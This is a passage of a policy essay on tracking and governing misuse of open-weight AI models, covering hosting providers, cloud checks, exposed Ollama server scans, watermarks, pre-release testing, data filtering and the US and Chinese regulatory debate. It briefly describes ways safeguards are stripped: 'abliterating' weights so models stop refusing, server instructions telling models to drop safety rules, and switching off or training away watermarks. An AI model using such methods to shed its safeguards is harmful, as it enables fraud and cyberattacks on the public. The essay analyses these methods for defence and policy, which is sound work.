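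Even so, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after Zhipu published the weights. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks that some called "Black October", he had become nervous about that argument, though he still largely stood by it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He points out that an attacker who has found a flaw still has to complete several steps, such as luring people to a malicious website.

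The quiet weeks and the wave of disclosures are both weak evidence about misuse of GLM-5.3. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A disclosure doesn't show which model, if any, was used to find the flaw, or whether a criminal found it first.

### Whether closed models are misused more

Most published cases of misuse concern closed models, especially Claude and ChatGPT. Such cases are much easier to find than those involving open-weight models, so their larger number is not good evidence that criminals prefer closed models.

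In a hypothetical example, 1,000 offenders use closed models and 2,000 use open ones. The developers of the closed models detect 20% of their offenders, or 200, and publish 5% of those cases, or ten. For the open models, investigators recover enough evidence to identify the model in only 0.5% of cases, or ten, and publish three of them. Open models then have twice as many offenders but fewer than a third as many published cases.

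Evidence from sources other than the developers has its own biases. Security firms will tend to find malware that calls a model, such as LameHug, because it carries traces of the model. They are more likely to miss fraud rings, since a scam letter looks the same whichever model wrote it.

Criminals may still misuse closed models more, because these models are stronger, easier to use and far better known. The Cambodian scammers who asked ChatGPT for tax advice, for example, clearly didn't put privacy first. But the number of published cases can't establish this, or the opposite claim that most misuse has already moved to open models.

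### Whether monitoring only moves misuse elsewhere

Monitoring does some good unless nearly every offender a developer bans switches to an open-weight model and then does as much harm as before. Critics can argue that monitoring achieves little because anyone who is banned will switch.

Some of the offenders described earlier did switch or continue elsewhere. The chikungunya platform sent some requests to a more permissive model, though Anthropic did not say whether that model was open-weight. The Malian phone surveillance system runs on local models, and the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

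But the chikungunya platform's operator and the network that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba both kept using Claude, a closed model, through other accounts after bans. They would have had little reason to risk another ban if open models had served them equally well.

Offenders who use open models may not have chosen them to avoid monitoring. TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity with hackers to performance and customisation. Open models are also cheap. AISI put the cost of one long run on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang that chose DeepSeek to save money would have chosen it even if nobody monitored Claude.

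Research on ordinary crime gives some reason to doubt that displacement is usually complete. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. It found displacement in 26% of the observations where it was examined, and in 27% crime also fell in places or ways that the measure had not targeted. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the original reduction in crime. Displacement may well be more common with AI, however, because a fraudster can download another model in an afternoon, which is easier than a burglar finding another street.

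How easily an offender can switch to an open model probably depends on what the offender needs. The fraud ring could switch easily, because older open models write good enough letters. An attacker who needs the strongest cyber capabilities would have to accept a weaker model or wait several months for an open one to catch up. During those months, defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix flaws, and AISI gives this preparation time as one reason the gap between closed and open models matters. Monitoring is therefore likely to achieve more against misuse that needs the strongest capabilities than against ordinary fraud.

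No published study measures how often people banned from a closed model move to an open one. A developer could start by using websites, malware or victims' reports to check which banned operations are still active six months later, and by looking for signs of which model they now use. For operations like the fraud ring's, which leave only letters, the developer could often tell that the scam had continued but not which model wrote the letters.

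## Tracking misuse of open-weight models without the developer's logs

When a developer can't see how people use its model, other organisations may hold part of the evidence. A company that runs the model for paying users may have every prompt, while a bank or police force may have only a victim's complaint.

### Hosting providers

A hosting provider can monitor and ban its users much as the developer of a closed model can. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host Chinese open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where they can be subject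 to legal orders.

Hosts of open-weight models have published much less than Anthropic or OpenAI about the misuse they find, so outsiders can't judge how well they monitor. They also have a commercial reason to do little monitoring, because several hosts sell access to identical weights and compete on price, and a host that pays for reviewers has higher costs than its rivals. A user banned by one host can get the same model from another within minutes, whereas a user banned from Claude has to find a way back in or accept a different model.

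For this reason, a legal duty on every host would work better than voluntary effort. A legislature could require any company that hosts a sufficiently capable model commercially to look for serious misuse, whoever trained the model. Determined users could still use a foreign host or buy their own hardware.

### Checks on cloud customers

Customers can also rent a machine from a cloud company and install the model themselves. The company knows who pays, which processors they rent, and which internet addresses the machine contacts. It doesn't normally see the prompts, and it may struggle to tell a machine generating scam letters from one rendering a film. The company can do most by verifying customers at sign-up and, after a complaint, by suspending the machine and preserving its disk for the police.

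In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. It would probably have missed the fraud ring, which only needs to run a small model and could rent servers through an American shell company.

Identity checks are also hard to add once a service has many customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Criminals can also get round cloud companies' identity checks, as they do developers'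 checks, or choose a cloud company in a country that doesn't require them.

### Model-sharing sites

Sites such as Hugging Face can see which modified versions of a model people publish. Some publishers "abliterate" a model, altering its weights so that it stops refusing requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored or abliterated versions, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. A site could test uploads for such changes, label or remove the most dangerous versions, and tell the original developer which safeguards people remove.

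Such testing would be affordable. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts about 338,000 versions derived from Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. If an automatic test took ten minutes on a processor that costs $2 an hour (invented figures), testing all of them would cost about $113,000. Interpreting the results would be harder, because safety researchers and security firms also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

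Legislatures can regulate these sites directly. From January 2027, California's AB 853 will forbid them from knowingly offering image, audio or video generators that don't add the disclosures required by state law. The rule doesn't cover text. A stricter law could make people identify themselves before downloading a model. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that identity checks would destroy open access and do little to reduce domestic misuse.

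People who want to avoid these sites can share weights directly. NTIA gives the example of Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

### Scans for exposed model servers

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. Researchers can find these exposed servers by trying Ollama's usual port (a numbered entry point for network traffic) on every public internet address and requesting a list of the installed models.

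*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned for servers daily for a year. It found them at 152,137 addresses in total, but at only 16,059 on the last day. About 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day each, and a monthly scan would have about a 1 in 30 chance of catching any one of those. The totals aren't exact counts of computers, because one home computer may appear under several addresses.

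Scans show which models people install but not what they use them for. The model Xu and colleagues saw most often was 271 megabytes, too small to help a hacker much. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, comes closer to showing intent. It identified 175,108 servers, at least 201 of which used standard instructions telling the model to drop its safety rules. There may be more, since the researchers could read only the instructions that servers disclosed. SentinelLABS also couldn't classify the network behind nearly a fifth of the servers, which makes their owners harder to contact.

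Criminals can also use other people's exposed servers. The owner pays for the electricity, and any investigation may lead to the owner first. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoy servers to study who connected to them. In 84 days they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 IP addresses. Most were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, but some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software or manipulate the model. The decoys gave simple replies and had no real model, so the study could not show what a fraudster would do with a working one. A decoy that ran a real model might record scam letters, but it would also be producing those letters for fraudsters.

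Cloud companies are the obvious candidates for a duty here. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for about 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations. These companies could warn customers or block outside access by default. Few owners seem to fix security flaws without prompting. When the researchers checked five flaws, at most 2.9% of the affected addresses had upgraded to a safe version by the end of the study. But closing these servers mainly protects their owners, and scans don't detect anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting.

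### Searches of malware, code and forums

Security firms search malware for a model's name, the address of a hosting provider or instructions written for a language model. CERT-UA identified the model behind LameHug this way. The malware can reveal exactly what an attacker asked the model to do, which no scan can. Searches of code repositories may catch a tool before anyone uses it, and criminal forums show which models offenders recommend to each other.

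There is a lot to search, since GitHub, the main site for sharing code, counted nearly 150,000 generative AI projects in 2024, as Özcan and colleagues note. Most were presumably harmless. The EU's Code already lists these searches among its example methods for developers, and a law could also require repositories to preserve malicious code they remove. Attackers can evade the searches by keeping their code private, or by storing the instructions on their own server rather than in the malware. The fraud ring writes no malware, so the searches would find it only if a member discussed the scam on a forum.

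### Marks that identify the model

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's output. In the method Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

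If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance roughly once in 100 million texts. A message of 30 tokens would have the same share of green tokens (21 of 30) by chance about once in 50. The method therefore works much better on a long letter than on a text message.

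Even a clear watermark match identifies the model, not the person who used it. With open weights, the user also controls the software that chooses each token and can switch the watermark off. Researchers have trained models to produce the watermark without that software, but Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that further training on ordinary text removed it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover this duty. That may help identify content from honest companies, but a careful fraud ring would disable or remove the marking.

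### Reports from victims

Victims' complaints are the fullest source of information about the harm, though they contain the least about the model. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 859,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of over $16 billion. A victim can supply the letters, the fake brokerage's web address and the account that received the money.

Governments could require banks and police to collect the original messages and share scam addresses with hosting providers, which could then search their logs. Fraudsters can't easily avoid leaving victims, although many victims are too ashamed to report the fraud. But a system that detects misuse only after people are harmed can't give warning of a biological weapon.

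### The fraud ring on three computers

Suppose the fraud ring uses the same open-weight model in three ways, and each time a bank gives investigators the brokerage's name and web address.

If the ring uses a hosting provider that keeps logs, an analyst can search the letters for the brokerage, find the accounts and ban them the same day. She has almost everything the developer of a closed model would have. If the provider deletes prompts immediately, she can't link any account to the brokerage.

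If the ring ran the model on a rented cloud machine, investigators have to start from the website. If the ring also managed the site from that machine, the web host's records will include the machine's address, and the cloud company can tell the police who rented it. With a court order, the police may also get the disk and find the letters on it, unless the ring encrypted or erased them.

If the ring runs the model on a computer in its flat, investigators have to rely on the website, the mail account and the bank transfers. Police solved fraud cases with such evidence long before language models existed, so they may still solve this one. But nobody can detect the scam from the ring's prompts and stop it before the first victim pays.

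| Substitute | Hosting provider | Rented cloud machine | Private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's monitoring | Accounts, payments and any stored letters | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud customer checks | The host's identity, if it rents its machines | Customer's stated identity, payments, login addresses | Nothing |
| Model-sharing site | Nothing about the ring | Perhaps a download from the machine's address | Perhaps a download from the flat's address |
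| Scans | Nothing about the ring | Model's name, if the ring leaves the server open | Model's name, if the ring leaves the server open |
| Malware, code and forum searches | Only what the ring posts | Only what the ring posts | Only what the ring posts |
| Watermark | Model's name, if the host adds a mark | Nothing if the ring switches it off | Nothing if the ring switches it off |
| Victims' reports | Letters, web address, bank accounts | Letters, web address, bank accounts | Letters, web address, bank accounts |

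### Measures before release

Most of these substitutes for the developer's logs detect misuse only after it has caused harm, and none makes it possible to withdraw the weights. The developer's decisions before release therefore matter more than they do for a closed model.

Testing an open-weight model with its refusals intact is of limited use, because an attacker will remove them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make a copy as dangerous as it could. It trained the copy on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. OpenAI reported that the modified model still did worse than o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level for both biology and cyberattacks. It judged that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, and published the weights.

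This is good evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with that model in mid-2025. But attackers can keep improving their methods after release, while the developer tests only once. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also criticise OpenAI for comparing the model with existing ones, a baseline that shifts as new models are released, and for making that assessment under its own rules without external oversight. If each of ten releases were 5% more dangerous than the one before, every developer could truthfully say its model added little danger, but the tenth model would be about 63% more dangerous than the starting point.

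Removing dangerous material from the training data could stop a model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

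The result is encouraging, but the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search tool or give it the right scientific papers. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. Removing hacking skills without damaging ordinary programming would be harder, and filtering could not stop a model from writing a friendly letter about a brokerage.

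Other methods try to erase knowledge after training or make the weights resist changes. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, critics say these methods can weaken useful abilities or fail against determined attackers. Anthropic suggests that modular training, which it has researched with AE Studio, might also make open models safer.

With a staged release, the developer gives a few people access first and widens access as it learns about the risks. It might offer a model only through its own servers for six months, study how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. The developer gets real usage data before it publishes the weights, which it can't undo. This works only if nobody leaks the weights first, and someone did leak those of Meta's first LLaMA model.

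Developers can also keep their most capable models closed. AI Frontiers describes this as an emerging consensus among US firms in 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the stronger GPT-5 and Meta delayed its largest open model. Keeping a model closed gives defenders more time, but this achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model.

China may soon restrict some open-weight releases by law. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports draft export controls with thresholds of 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a world top-ten ranking. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) says exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since 16 October, while the government considers the final rules. This interim system has not ended open-weight releases, since Moonshot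 published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

### Who should carry the duties

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that companies should have the same duty to reduce a capable model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish its weights, and that the government should ban models that fail their assessments. Anthropic also supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but opposes banning open models as a category.

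Critics reply that safety tests are pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by further training or by copying the models' abilities into another model. His answer understates the difference, because the provider of a closed model can screen customers' training data and ban those who misuse the service. His proposal is stronger if assessors modify the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even with such tests, developers of open and closed models can't have identical duties after release, because the developer of an open model doesn't receive logs of its use.

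MacCarthy expects a ban to work mainly through model-sharing sites and cloud companies. He compares it with bans on guns and pirated films, which reduce access without ending it. It is plausible that a ban would have this effect on the largest models, but not on small ones that people can share and run at home.

In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, argues that each party should be responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release decisions, model-sharing sites for the origin and integrity of files, product companies for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and bars can be liable for serving someone who is already drunk.

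Buytaert would let a government block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition. His principle works well for hosting providers, which control the service and can see the prompts, but poorly for a model running on a criminal's own computer, where no one else has control. Buytaert accepts that this loss of control is the strongest argument for restricting a release.

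Others want lighter duties for open models. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes permitting them by default and restricting one only if its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would work. It would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release, but not licences or broad liability for what other people do with a model. Its main argument is that companies that control their customers' access can meet such rules much more easily than developers of open models can.

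Much of the industry takes a similar view. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges the US government to avoid premature restrictions. It concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that openness lets more people find flaws and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic replies that nobody should assume defenders will gain more than attackers. In biology, someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. The industry's argument is more convincing for software, where defenders can often fix a flaw within days of finding it.

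Özcan and colleagues would allow an open release only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, with stricter conditions for more capable models. This is close to requiring a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They point out that the harm may become visible only after release, when the decision can't be reversed. AI Frontiers objects that such precaution is based on speculative risks and would leave users dependent on a few firms. The two sides disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. When the evidence is weak, Özcan and colleagues would keep a capable model closed, while AI Frontiers would allow its release.

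The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the exemption from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once these had passed independent risk evaluations. Like a safety case, this would make release depend on evidence, but it would also require companies to publish the models that pass.

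All sides of the debate over open models have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks is concerned that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the industry letter, earn money when customers run open models on their clouds. The companies' positions can also change. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI as a later signatory of the same letter, which Anthropic did not sign.

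### US policy since 2024

In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA reported to President Biden that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence, measuring how far open models trailed closed ones, and keeping enough experts to act if the danger grew. It acknowledged that this approach might reveal a dangerous capability only after someone had released a model that had it.

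In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. Some of the monitoring continues; NIST, for example, has estimated GLM-5.3's lag. But MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open-weight models, although he noted that little about the programme was public.

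The administration has been more concerned with where models come from. In summer 2026, officials considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open models, and Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". By mid-October the government had not put the models' developers on its trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower approach of banning government purchases, using technical defences against copying, and supporting American open models. None of these measures would show how people misuse a downloaded model.

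A future licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### What restrictions would cost

Critics of restricting open-weight models emphasise privacy, research, competition and independence from a few firms. The privacy benefit is clearest for people who run a model on their own machine. A hospital that does so avoids the risk that a court will override a provider's promise to delete data, as happened to OpenAI's users in 2025. People who use a hosting provider give up much of this benefit, so requiring hosts to look for serious misuse would reduce privacy less than banning the publication of weights.

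Researchers also need model weights for some kinds of work. O'Brien and colleagues could test whether the effects of filtering lasted through further training only because they could modify the models. Without access to weights, outsiders would have to take developers' word for how well many safeguards work, although Anthropic is right that access doesn't guarantee better safeguards. Giving vetted researchers access to the most dangerous models would preserve some of this benefit, but it would exclude anyone the developer or government didn't approve.

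The argument that open weights strengthen competition has support on both sides of the debate. Anthropic agrees that they do for at least some uses, and the Manhattan Institute explains that rival hosts push the price of an open model towards the cost of running it. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would leave most of this competition in place, but expensive requirements on every release could drive out universities and small companies.

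The events of June 2026 are a strong argument for independence from model suppliers. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a government order, and its customers lost access. A company running an open-weight model could have kept using it. Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones.

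A user who has their own copy of a model still depends on the company that trained it. SentinelLABS found that thousands of separately run servers relied on a few model families from a small number of developers. If China adopts its draft controls, a foreign hospital could keep using the Chinese model it has downloaded, but it might not get the next version.
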